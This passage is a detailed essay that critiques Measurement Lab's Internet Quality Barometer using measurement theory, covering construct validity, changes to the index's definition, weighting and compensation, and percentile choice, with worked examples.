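Temperature also began as a rough idea, and people now accept that thermometers measure it rather than replace it with a different concept. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang describes how this happened even though scientists had no independent way to check the first instruments.

People first judged hot and cold by touch. They trusted early instruments, which showed changes in heat but had no numbered scale, partly because the instruments usually agreed with touch. Later, when the two disagreed, people trusted the instruments instead. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, and it made more sense to conclude that touch was unreliable than that the water had two temperatures.

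A numbered temperature scale needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. But checking whether water always boils at the same temperature required a thermometer, and thermometers relied on fixed points. Investigators used the imperfect thermometers they had, and found that the boiling temperature varied with the air pressure and even with the vessel. They also found that the temperature of the steam above the water was steadier than that of the water, so they used steam to make better thermometers.

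The same difficulty arose between the fixed points. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol or air could agree at freezing and boiling but differ in between, and nobody could test which fluid expanded evenly without already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so Regnault preferred air. His test could not prove that air thermometers were right, but it gave him a reason to reject mercury for precise work at high temperatures. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer.

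Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people use a standard they know is imperfect to build a better one, then use the new standard to correct the old one.

The process also exposed a bad scale. The 18th-century potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil the mercury and melt the glass of an ordinary thermometer. He based a scale on how much clay shrinks at high temperatures. When he converted it to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that the scale put the melting point of silver at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Every chemist knew that a silver crucible melts soon after it glows bright red, and the little extra fuel this took could not account for such a jump. Daniell could see the error without a better thermometer because people already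 knew a good deal about what fire does to metal.

### Which of these features internet quality shares

Throughput resembles temperature quite closely. Researchers can set a line's capacity in the laboratory and see which test's result is closer to it, which Regnault could not do for temperature. They can also explain why the tests disagree on long paths and correct for the difference.

Overall internet quality has the same starting point. People judge connections before anyone scores them, and they would agree about many of the best and worst. We can also make rough causal checks like Daniell's. For example, quality should not rise if an engineer adds delay to a line or makes it lose packets.

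Nobody has yet run a test like Regnault's on the IQB. One could score the same regions separately with NDT, Ookla and Cloudflare data and check whether the scores agree. M-Lab's *IQB Meets Reliability* announces a fellowship for Zeynep Arslan to study the index's stability and reliability more generally. Regnault used disagreement to reject an instrument, but the IQB's formula averages it into the score, so a faulty dataset can go on affecting the result.

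The biggest difference between temperature and internet quality is that the standard for quality changes over time. Measurement Lab notes that a connection people considered high-quality in 2000, or even in 2010, would struggle with the most popular uses of 2024. Water that boiled in 1780 was as hot as water that boils under the same conditions now, so successive thermometers could measure its temperature more accurately. A new definition of internet quality may correct a mistake in the old one or reflect a change in what people want. The example of temperature is a good reason to revise a rough measure, but it doesn't show that revisions of a quality score will settle on one answer.

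### When the definition changes

Measurement Lab's plan for numbered versions allows for such changes. Under the plan, a committee would vote on each new version of the global index, and people should always use the latest. Measurement Lab considers it "a feature, not a bug" that it expects scores from different versions to conflict sometimes and its understanding of quality to change.

A rising score then becomes harder to read. Imagine that Measurement Lab drops gaming from the index between 2026 and 2028, and that all activities have equal weight. A region has these scores:

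| Year | Gaming | Each other activity | IQB with gaming | IQB without gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2028 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If each year's report uses the definition in force that year, the region's score rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Under the old definition, the whole rise comes from better connections, but under the new one quality did not change and the rise comes only from the change of definition. More data cannot settle which description is right, because the disagreement is about whether gaming should count as part of internet quality.

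Measurement Lab (M-Lab) can score both years under both versions of the definition. If the score rises under each, the improvement does not depend on the change of definition. *Evolution of NDT* describes a system for reprocessing M-Lab's archived results, which should allow it to rescore old months.

Rescoring does not help when the test itself has changed. The same article lists both upgrades to the test and real improvements to the internet among the reasons why measured performance has risen almost everywhere over the long term. M-Lab hopes to separate the two by comparing results from before and after each upgrade. M-Lab's *The majority of NDT clients have migrated to ndt7* (2020) describes such a comparison for users with round trips under 25 ms who had taken one test before the switch to the new version and one after. The old version was much more likely to give the longer round trip.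 A region that narrowly missed a 20 ms threshold might therefore pass after the switch even if its network had not changed. M-Lab advises people to mark the date of each switch when they present data from both sides of it, which fits Bridgman's view that different ways of measuring define different concepts.

In the first test of the index, about 30% of countries improved and 10% declined between October 2024 and October 2025. According to the paper, changes greater than 0.2 may come from too few measurements. A change of definition or test would be another reason for caution in later comparisons.

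Regions may make custom versions, which raises the same problem between places. The nearest thing to a working example is the schools prototype described in M-Lab's *Connectivity CoP — May Session Recap*, which covers 66 urban and 15 rural schools in Moldova. It uses the 95th percentile to estimate what a school's network can deliver and the 50th to estimate what people there usually get. Internet Society (2025) slides on the plan suggest requiring more bandwidth for group video calls and allowing for smaller file transfers. These changes are sensible for a school, but they mean that a school and a country that both score 0.8 have not met the same standard.

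M-Lab invites people to adjust the school version's thresholds and weights and see whether it flags the schools they would expect. This is similar to how people first checked thermometers against the feeling of heat. The check would be less useful if people kept adjusting the numbers until the score matched their expectations, because then the score could never show that an expectation was wrong.

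Two regions can still be compared if both use the same version. Suppose region A scores 0.3 for gaming and 0.9 for everything else, while region B scores 0.85 for all six activities. B leads 0.85 to 0.80 when gaming is included, but A leads 0.90 to 0.85 when it isn't. If A publishes only the gaming-free score and B only the global one, A appears ahead, and readers can't tell from the two numbers that they measure different things. If both regions publish both scores, readers can see that the order depends on gaming and decide whether gaming should count.

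## What would show that a score measures what it claims to

Suppose two regions use the same version of the IQB, and one scores 0.9 and the other 0.6. The scores are comparable, but they could still measure something other than internet quality, such as how rich the regions are. Psychologists have a lot of experience with this problem, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either.

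### Construct validity and the evidence for it

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl held that the question of construct validity arises whenever no single outcome or set of test items fully defines what the tester wants to measure. If everyone agreed that internet "quality" just meant download speed, M-Lab would only have to check that it measured download speed correctly.

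Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test that is supposed to measure anxiety. Students' scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) But ambitious students might sweat too, so the test could be measuring ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. The weak correlations matter as much as the strong ones, because scores on a test of ambition should correlate with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations its "nomological network". A test gains support when its scores match predictions based on this network.

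Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that a score measures what it claims to. One is content evidence, which is about whether the parts of a measure cover what the construct includes. The IQB has some content evidence because the activities it covers come from consumer research, but M-Lab did not sample them systematically from everything people do online.

Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same thing. In the laboratory, for example, Ookla's test and NDT gave similar speeds when round-trip times were short. If two measures disagree, either measure could be wrong or the construct could be poorly conceived, and the disagreement alone can't show which.

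Criterion evidence compares a measure with an outcome that people already accept as a standard. In the same laboratory tests, MacMillan and colleagues set the line's capacity themselves, so they could tell that NDT's results on very long paths were too low. This check isn't possible for a line's "quality", because nobody can set quality to a known value.

Discriminant evidence shows that a score is not tracking something it shouldn't. *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)*, the first test of the index, found a correlation of only 0.15 between a country's score and the number of speed tests run there, so countries probably don't score well just because many people test their connections. This addresses only one rival explanation, though. The paper also could not find a number of tests above which scores become reliable, although it tentatively suggests several hundred.

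In the same paper, countries' scores at the 50th and 75th percentiles had a correlation of 0.8. This is good evidence that choosing between those two percentiles doesn't change the broad pattern, but weak evidence of validity. Both sets of scores come from the same tests and formula, so they would probably agree even if the formula measured the wrong thing.

### Consequences or causes

The psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity more broadly in 1989, as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it (quoted in Larroulet Philippi, 2021, *Valid for What?*). The judgement also covers the potential consequences of using the score. For example, a ministry might give broadband grants to every region with an IQB score below 0.7. If one region has excellent lines in its main town and terrible ones in its villages,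 the town could lift the region's score to 0.8, and the villages would get nothing. For Messick, this result would bear on whether the score is valid for awarding grants.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer is valid because changes in temperature make the mercury expand or contract, regardless of how people use the reading. An advantage of this definition is that people can reject the ministry's grant scheme without calling the score invalid.

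Larroulet Philippi objects that the causal definition doesn't settle how much of the variation in scores the attribute has to cause. If the attribute must cause all of it, no intelligence test is valid, since motivation and mood also affect the results. If any influence is enough, the definition counts far too many tests as valid. For example, if intelligence slightly raises people's incomes, and richer people take more holidays, then a survey of how many holidays people take would be a valid intelligence test.

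Larroulet Philippi argues that any fixed level in between would suit some purposes and not others. The Hamilton scale, a questionnaire about depression, includes questions about sleep. It may be good enough for comparing how common depression is in two regions. But in a drug trial, a sleeping pill could improve patients' scores without relieving their depression. He concludes that we have to ask what an instrument is valid for.

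Whether the IQB is a good measure seems to depend on what it is used for. An index calculated at the 95th percentile might be good enough to find regions where even the best connections are poor. But it would be a bad way to judge whether a subsidy had helped most residents, because new lines for a small minority could raise the score.

### Could internet quality cause anything?

Under the causal definition, the IQB is valid only if internet quality causes the measurements that go into it. But the causation seems to run the other way. For example, a damaged cable causes packet loss, and we then call the connection's quality worse because packets were lost.

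*Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) discusses a similar case, socioeconomic status, which sociologists work out from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises a person's status, not the other way round. Psychometricians call a construct like this formative, because its indicators make it up. A reflective construct causes its indicators, as when a dominant personality leads people to agree that they would like power over others.

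The IQB treats internet quality as formative. *Indexing vs. Measuring* proposes reserving "measure" for the results of reflective models and calling formative ones "index models". By that usage, the IQB is an index, and "barometer" is a slightly misleading name, since a real barometer responds to air pressure that exists whether or not anyone measures it.

Congestion can slow downloads, delay messages and lose packets all at once, so a hidden cause can lie behind these measurements. But the measurements are then evidence of congestion, which is only part of what makes a connection bad. A distant server causes long delays even without congestion.

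A strong pattern in the measurements also would not prove that a single attribute causes them. *Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* describes a 1978 study in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated the results as answers to a test. The results fitted a standard measurement model perfectly, although they did not reflect any ability. Brauer, Day and Graham, in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, use the term "measurement fiction" for a label attached to correlated things that have no unified cause.

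Internet quality might still have effects of its own. People say they lost a job interview because of bad internet, and they are often right that something about the connection was to blame. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* discusses a test for whether the aggregate itself belongs in such an explanation. The test requires all its components to have the same effect on the outcome. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease because it combines HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently. Nobody can predict the effect of raising the total without knowing which of them rose.

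The IQB fails in the same way. With one dataset and equal weights for the six activities, a region gains about 0.05 whether it starts to pass the upload requirement for online backup or the latency requirement for gaming. The first change helps somebody backing up photographs but may do nothing for a gamer, so raising the IQB by 0.05 has no single effect on either of them.

The paper suggests choosing an outcome first and then weighting a construct's components by how well they predict it, rather than giving up such constructs. The weights would depend on the outcome. For example, the best weights on income and education for predicting life expectancy may differ from those for predicting happiness. A network index could similarly use one set of weights fitted to how people rate their video calls and another for games. The IQB already scores each activity separately, which is a step towards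 this, but its weights come from experts' opinions about importance.

### What users' ratings can add

Researchers who study quality of experience (how good a service seems to its users) collect the ratings such an index would need. They often report a mean opinion score, which is the average rating, usually on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In a typical experiment, people use the same service under several network conditions and rate it each time.

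Imagine that 24 people each make the same short video call at four different delays, in random order and without knowing which delay they have. These invented figures show what the researchers might find:

| Delay (ms) | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3 |
| 150 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 3.4 |
| 600 | 2.0 |

The first extra 100 ms of delay lowers ratings by only 0.1 points, while the next 150 ms lowers them by 0.8. With enough results like these, researchers can fit a curve that predicts ratings from delay. According to the literature reviewed in *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)*, real curves are typically not straight lines either, and they differ between applications. Pauses and changes in picture resolution matter most for streamed video, loading time for web pages, and delay and its variability for games.

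A mean opinion score has weaknesses of its own. If half the callers give a 5 and half give a 1, the average is 3, the same as if everybody had given a 3. Ratings also depend on what people expect, so callers who are used to poor connections may give higher ratings. But the experiment shows whether users notice a change in the network, which a panel of engineers can only estimate.

The IQB relies on a panel of more than 60 internet experts, whom M-Lab consulted in workshops and interviews. They drew on experience, related studies and general knowledge of the field. This approach is practical because experts can consider six activities and four requirements in a single survey, whereas experiments on every combination would take a long time and might be out of date when the applications changed. The experts' answers are still predictions about users, and M-Lab could test the most important ones.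 If experts say that a video call needs a certain latency, users should rate calls that meet it clearly higher than calls with much higher latency.

Checking a whole region's score against ratings would be harder, because a rating describes one person's connection, while the IQB calculates a separate regional value for each measurement. Suppose half the homes in a region have fast lines with long delays, and the other half have slow lines with short delays. If the index takes the region's best results for each measurement, the region passes on both speed and latency, although no single home does. M-Lab could find out how often this happens by scoring each speed test on its own and counting how many pass on every measurement.

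### Validation that avoids theory

Researchers who collect ratings and correlations may still not have a good idea of which results should count in a measure's favour. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), philosophers who study the measurement of well-being, make this complaint in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* They accept the logic of construct validation but think that in practice it avoids theory.

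Alexandrova and Haybron use the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire with five items, as an example. When its designers tested it in 1985, they compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from a long interview about how active and self-directed they were. The correlation was 0.43, which psychologists regard as adequate. It means the two sets of results shared about 18% of their variation (0.43 squared). But a much higher or lower figure might also have looked plausible. Alexandrova and Haybron point out that nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else, and that common sense supports both the view that money buys happiness and the view that it doesn't.

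The choice between measures of well-being can depend on what the researcher hoped to see. Questionnaires that ask people to evaluate their lives correlate more strongly with material prosperity, while questionnaires about feelings correlate more strongly with things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers prefer the first kind because it responds more to income and government, but that is a good reason only if well-being depends heavily on them. More statistics can't settle whether it does without some view of what well-being is.

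Avoiding theory can also lead to measuring the wrong things. The Positive and Negative Affect Scale includes "attentive" and "alert", but not joy, sadness or anxiety. Its designers used statistics to shorten a long list of English words for moods. Alexandrova and Haybron compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Speed tests carry the same risk because people usually can't complete one when their line is dead, so the data are worst for the outages that people complain about.

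Their remedy is to also ask about a measure's "normative validity", which is whether it respects what is important about its construct. They would like every validation paper to discuss this at least briefly.

A defender of current practice could answer that theory often comes after measurement, as it did with thermometers. Cronbach and Meehl compare thermometers with early intelligence tests. People accepted the tests because they agreed with teachers' judgements, but psychologists later trusted the tests more than the teachers. Philosophers also disagree about well-being, so a measure built on one theory might convince only people who already hold that theory.

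This is a good answer to anyone who wants a finished theory before measurement begins, but Alexandrova and Haybron ask for much less. The comparison with thermometers is also limited, because physicists could discover what mercury was responding to, but no such discovery will show whether a day without any connection is worse than a month of slow uploads. M-Lab did some of what Alexandrova and Haybron recommend by starting with the activities people want a connection for, but its plan for checking the finished score is more open to their criticism.

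### Would agreement with GDP validate the IQB?

*Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)* proposes correlating countries' scores with GDP per person, broadband penetration (how many people have a broadband subscription) and provider market concentration. The paper presents this as a way to help establish "concurrent validity", which is criterion evidence that researchers collect at the same time as the score.

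A speed test can be checked against a known capacity, but GDP is not that kind of standard for internet quality. At best, we expect GDP to be higher where connections are good, and it is probably higher where they are fast too, since richer countries can afford newer lines. Suppose download speed has a correlation of 0.8 with GDP and also 0.8 with the IQB. Even if the IQB had no connection with GDP except through speed, its correlation with GDP would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Download speed alone would do better, at 0.8, so the IQB's seemingly good result would not show whether adding latency, packet loss and six activities had improved the measure.

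Broadband penetration has the same problem, and it also measures how many people have a connection rather than how good the connections are. A country could have excellent connections that only a tenth of its people can afford. If the IQB gave that country a low score to match its low penetration, the score would understate the quality of its connections.

For market concentration, it isn't clear which result should count in the score's favour. Competition may push providers to improve their networks, but a large provider may find it easier to pay for new ones. Unless M-Lab says in advance which effect it expects to be stronger, it could explain either result afterwards.

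Differences in who runs speed tests could distort all these comparisons. Participation varies with income, device type and whether people live in cities. If most tests in a poor country come from well-off people in the capital, its score will be too high, which will weaken the correlation with GDP.

A very high correlation would also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl say that an intelligence test item that correlates at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", because it would leave almost no room for differences between children of the same age. Similarly, an IQB that correlated at 0.95 with GDP would measure little besides how rich countries are. If M-Lab adjusted the index until it matched GDP, policymakers could not use it to find out whether poorer countries had managed to build good networks.

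The comparison is still worth making as a check for gross errors, although passing such an easy check adds little support for the score. If rich countries with modern networks consistently scored below poor ones with hardly any infrastructure, M-Lab should suspect a mistake in the data or code.

Better evidence would come from cases where the IQB and a speed test disagree. Researchers could choose pairs of regions with the same median download speed but different IQB scores, and ask a representative sample of residents in each to rate their calls, streams and games over several weeks. If people in the higher-scoring regions gave clearly better ratings, the IQB would have measured something about internet quality that download speed did not. The researchers should then check whether the score predicts ratings in new regions better than speed and latency do together, because those two numbers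 might work just as well as the whole formula.

Separate scores for each activity allow a more demanding test. A region's gaming score should predict how people there rate their connection for gaming better than it predicts how they rate it for backups. If every activity's score predicted every rating equally well, the division into six activities would add nothing.

An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. An engineer could reduce latency on some randomly chosen lines without changing their speeds. Activity scores should rise where latency had been too high to meet the threshold, and users' ratings should rise too. If the scores rose but users noticed no difference, M-Lab would have a good reason to change the thresholds or weights.

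### When people are rewarded for the score

A measure can pass all these tests and still become less valid once people have a reason to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Under Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will distort both the number and the activity it was meant to monitor.

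Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction that the psychologist Harold Gulliksen drew about coaching for exams. A test still measures intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score.

Download speed could lose its value as a sign of quality in the same way. Suppose the best-run networks at first have both high speeds and short delays, so a fast line is usually a good one. Customers then choose providers by advertised speed, and the providers spend their money on speed alone. The speed figures are still accurate, but customers can no longer infer much about delay from them.

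Increasing speed can even increase delay, because the large buffers that help keep a line full during a download also make packets wait. If 10 megabits of data are waiting in a buffer on a 20 Mb/s line, a video call packet that joins the queue waits half a second. A speed test that reports only throughput would not measure that wait, so a provider who cared only about the test would have no reason to shorten it.

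This shows how the long emphasis on bandwidth could have made delays worse, but not that it did. Engineers also had a good reason to use large buffers, which prevent packet loss. Delay may also have stayed poor in many places because few people paid attention to it. That would be a failure of the measure even if nobody distorted anything.

M-Lab aims to change what providers and governments have a reason to improve. If a region can get a high score only by meeting requirements for latency and packet loss as well as speed, then working towards the score should give people better calls and games. In Gulliksen's terms, this would be coaching that also improves the schoolwork. This is a strong argument that some targets are much less harmful to aim at than others, so Goodhart's law does not make all measures equally hopeless.

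The percentile a score uses affects which connections a provider has to improve to raise it. M-Lab describes the 95th percentile as the best observed performance, so a provider could raise a region's score at that percentile by upgrading the lines behind the top few per cent of tests. It would have to improve more ordinary connections if the score used the 50th percentile.

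## How combining measurements can change the verdict

Two people can agree on every measurement from a region and still disagree about whether its internet is good if they combine the measurements differently. M-Lab combines measurements mainly at two points. It reduces everyone's speed tests to one value per measurement, and later averages the resulting passes and failures. The arithmetic is so familiar that its many assumptions are easy to miss.

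### What an average takes for granted

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four kinds of scale:

- Nominal: the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts.
- Ordinal: the numbers give an order, like places in a race. The winner may have finished a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up.
- Interval: equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the thing, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
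- Ratio: the zero means none, so ratios make sense too, as they do for download speed.

Stevens separated the scales by how far we can renumber them without losing information. We can renumber an ordinal scale in any way that keeps the order, but a ratio scale only by multiplying it by a constant, as when we convert megabits to kilobits. If a conclusion changes when somebody picks a different but equally good numbering, the measurements don't support it.

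Suppose three experts rate the importance of latency as 5, 2 and 2, and that of packet loss as 4, 3 and 3. The averages are 3 and 3.33, so packet loss seems to matter more. But if the ratings only express an order, the top rating could be 10 instead of 5. Latency would then average 4.67 and rank above packet loss. The medians would stay at 2 for latency and 3 for packet loss.

To average ratings from 1 to 5, we have to assume that every step on the scale is the same size. This is doubtful for the survey behind the IQB's weights, in which a 5 meant that nothing else mattered, so the step from 4 to 5 looks much bigger than the step from 3 to 4. A mean opinion score depends on the same assumption about users' ratings.

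Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal numbers often gives useful results. The statistician Frederic Lord (1953) went further in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, a satire about a professor who sells shirt numbers from a machine. When the first-year students complain that their numbers are too low, a statistician averages them and shows that this is unlikely to be chance. Shirt numbers are only names, but their average is informative here because the question is whether the machine gave out low numbers by chance. Lord was right that the permissible arithmetic depends on the question. But the IQB's weights are supposed to show how much each measurement matters, so the size of the steps between them is important.

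The formula divides each weight by the total, which makes sense only if the ratings form a ratio scale, with equal steps and a zero that means "no importance". The survey's lowest rating was 1, which meant "it doesn't matter at all". Upload speed has that weight for audio streaming, yet it still makes up a twelfth of the audio score.

Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 would fix this, but it would also change a verdict. Under the published weights, a region that fails only latency just passes for gaming, with 12/17, or 0.71. The renumbering subtracts 1 from every weight, so latency counts for 4 out of 13 and the region scores 9/13, or 0.69. The region no longer counts as good for gaming, even though the experts' answers and the networks are unchanged.

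### When good speeds make up for long delays

In a weighted average, success in one respect offsets failure in another. Writers on indices call this compensation. To see how much of it the IQB allows, take a region that fails the latency requirement for every activity and passes everything else. Assume one dataset, no summary rating like Apple's, and equal weights for the six activities. The weights that Ohlsen and colleagues published then give these scores:

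| Use case | Latency's share of the weights | Score without latency | Meets 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online backup | 2/14 | 0.86 | yes |
| Video conferencing | 4/16 | 0.75 | yes |
| Audio streaming | 3/12 | 0.75 | yes |
| Video streaming | 4/14 | 0.71 | yes |
| Gaming | 5/17 | 0.71 | yes |
| Web browsing | 4/13 | 0.69 | no |
| Whole IQB | | 0.74 | yes |

The region passes for gaming but fails for web browsing, even though the experts gave latency a higher weight for gaming. Browsing's weights have a smaller total, so latency makes up a larger share of it. A higher latency weight couldn't have made the region fail for gaming. With the other three weights at 4, failing on latency would pull the score below 0.7 only if latency's weight were above 5.14, and the scale stops at 5.

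The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns about this misreading of weights. In an average, the weights set how much a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another, and they need not match how important anyone thinks each component is. Under the gaming weights, passing on packet loss makes up for four fifths of a failure on latency. The survey had no question about that trade-off, and experts who called latency the only thing that matters would presumably have rejected it.

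A region can completely fail any one of the four requirements, not just latency, and still meet the cut-off that Measurement Lab uses for a high-quality internet experience. A region that fails only packet loss, for every activity, has an overall score of 0.72. The score is 0.73 if it fails only download speed and 0.81 if it fails only upload speed. A region that completely fails two requirements can't meet the cut-off, because it can score at most 0.55.

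High speed can reasonably compensate for some delay. A fast line can fill a video player's buffer well ahead of the viewer, so that later delays don't interrupt the film, and someone whose photos upload overnight has little reason to care about delay. But in those cases the extra speed is what compensates, and the IQB gives no credit for speed beyond the passing mark, so a line that only just passes on download offsets as much delay as one that is ten times faster. On a video call, extra speed helps little once the capacity is sufficient, because the voices still arrive late.

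### Taking the lowest score, or multiplying

Scoring each activity by its lowest requirement score prevents high scores from compensating for low ones. Under this minimum rule, the region with long delays would score 0 for gaming and every other activity.

This rule suits cases where every requirement is necessary, but it discards a lot of information. A region that failed all four requirements would also score 0, and fixing three of them would not change its score. The rule also relies heavily on every measurement being accurate. Even NDT's packet loss figure, which Measurement Lab wants to count for less, could reduce a region's score to 0 on its own.

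A geometric mean is a compromise. It multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that for six equally weighted activities the index would be the sixth root of their product. Good results still help, but a very bad one does more damage than in an ordinary average. Three invented regions show the difference:

| Activity scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all six | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
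| 0.9 for five, 0.3 for gaming | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1 for five, 0 for gaming | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

The region with no usable gaming leads under the ordinary average and comes last under the other two rules.

If M-Lab used a geometric mean in the lower tiers of the IQB, it would get the same result as the minimum rule when there is only one dataset. Each requirement then scores either 1 or 0, and a single 0 makes the product 0. The geometric mean would be useful there only if near misses earned partial scores. A simpler fix would be to keep the average and add a veto, so that a region that fails on latency can't count as high-quality for gaming, whatever its score, though someone would have to decide which requirements deserve a veto.

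The United Nations Development Programme uses the Human Development Index to compare countries on health, education and income. Until 2010, the index was the ordinary average of a country's three scores. In that year's report, the programme switched to a geometric mean so that a strong score in one area would no longer fully make up for a weak score in another.

The economist Martin Ravallion (2012) argued in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula greatly reduced the value of a longer life in poor countries compared with rich ones, a side effect most users wouldn't notice. For example, a poor country might score 0.50 for health, 0.50 for education and 0.20 for income. If people then die younger, so that its health score falls to 0.48, while its income score rises to 0.21, the ordinary average drops from 0.400 to 0.397 but the geometric mean rises from 0.368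 to 0.369. The geometric mean responds to percentage changes, and the 5% rise in the income score outweighs the 4% fall in the health score.

Ravallion thought another formula could have limited how far high scores offset low ones without doing most of this damage, and he wanted the programme to state its trade-offs openly. For anybody revising the IQB, the lesson is to work out how a new rule would treat weak regions before adopting it, because an objection to the old rule doesn't show that the new one is better.

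### Choosing one test to stand for a region

Before this averaging, M-Lab chooses a percentile, which determines the part of the population each value describes. Whose experience should count is a value judgment, but the arithmetic causes problems even apart from that judgment.

A high value is good for speed but bad for delay and packet loss. Taken literally, Measurement Lab's rule of using the 95th percentile for every measurement means checking whether a region's best speeds and worst delays are good enough.

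M-Lab corrected the problem in a later guide to its data. The guide calls the reversal a "polarity quirk" and explains that the IQB uses the 95th percentile for speed, with the 5th or the 50th for latency. Further down, it gives the 5th as the IQB's convention for latency and loss. The choice between the 5th and the 50th matters a great deal. Imagine twenty tests in a region whose speeds and packet loss meet every requirement. The lowest latency is 15 ms, the tenth lowest is 60 ms and the nineteenth is 180 ms. By the latency thresholds in the framework's main table, the results are:

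| Percentile used for latency | Value | Activities that pass on latency | IQB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 15 ms | all six | 1.00 |
| 50th | 60 ms | online backup only | 0.77 |
| 95th | 180 ms | none | 0.74 |

The guide also contradicts its own definition of the 5th percentile by describing it as the lowest latency that 95% of users achieve. In the example, only 5% of tests had a latency of 15 ms or less, while 95% had 180 ms or less. A policymaker who relied on the guide's description would think that nearly all users had a latency of 15 ms or less.

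A further choice makes the latency figure more optimistic. M-Lab calculates the IQB from its *Monthly Stats*, files that each summarize one month of NDT results. According to M-Lab's introduction to these files, the latency columns hold each test's minimum round-trip time. In another guide, M-Lab calls this the best-case latency of an unloaded line and notes that delay often rises sharply when the line is busy. Taking the 5th percentile of these minimums gives a figure close to the lowest latency recorded in any test.

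The difference in latency between idle and busy lines is large enough to change the results. If the IQB used average loaded latency, even Moldova, which had the lowest in Cloudflare's figures at 73 ms, would fail the 50 ms threshold for web browsing. Somebody on a video call while a housemate uploads files experiences this loaded latency, which the index doesn't record.

Taking each percentile separately also hides whether the fast tests were the ones with short delays. According to the documentation for the project's code, *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)*, the pipeline stores percentile summaries, then applies the thresholds and weights to them. Scoring each test on its own and reporting the share that pass would avoid both this problem and the polarity problem, but that share would be more easily distorted by who runs the tests.

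### People who test when something is wrong

NDT tests are voluntary, and people typically run them when they suspect a problem or are doing research. According to *Internet Quality Barometer (IQB)*, the first test of the index, this can reduce the lower percentiles in particular. M-Lab warns that its summaries describe these tests, not all internet users.

Suppose a town has 100 households, 90 with working lines at 120 Mb/s and 10 with faulty lines at 10 Mb/s. If each household tests once, the median is 120 Mb/s. If the households with faulty lines test ten times each and the others once, 100 of the 190 results are slow. The median then falls to 10 Mb/s even though nine households in ten have fast lines, while the 75th percentile stays at 120 Mb/s.

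This is a good argument for a high percentile, but a high percentile can also hide real differences. In a second town, 40 households have slow lines and every household tests once. The 75th percentile there is also 120 Mb/s, so the two towns tie, although the second has four times as many slow lines. The medians, 10 Mb/s for the first town and 120 Mb/s for the second, rank the towns in the wrong order. No percentile correctly reflects the lines in both towns, because the results don't show how often each household tested. Testing a random sample of lines at random times would show how common slow lines are in each town, but it would be much more expensive.

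More tests reduce random error but don't remove this bias. Ookla includes a country in its ranking only if the 95% confidence interval for its median speed lies within 5% of the median. That rule excludes medians that could change substantially with a different sample of tests, but a million tests from people with faulty connections could still satisfy it. As a rough guide, M-Lab advises against using percentiles from fewer than 30 tests, and recommends more than 500 for the 5th or 95th. With 40 tests, only two lie above the 95th percentile, so one unusual household can move it. The IQB's recommended percentile therefore needs more tests than a median does, and small towns and small providers often have too few.

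The location of the test servers can make a region's internet look worse than it is, the opposite of the effect of the optimistic percentiles. M-Lab places its servers with transit providers, the companies that carry traffic between networks, so test traffic may travel further than a request for a popular website. A region may then fail on latency even though its residents' everyday browsing is quick.

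### What happened when M-Lab changed the percentile

The first test of the index (2026) examined how much the choice of percentile matters in real data. Its main experiment recalculated IQB scores for every country and some smaller areas, changing only the percentile.

Zambia reached a perfect score only at the 90th percentile, while the United States reached one at the 75th. According to the paper, this suggests that good connections are limited to a smaller part of Zambia's population.

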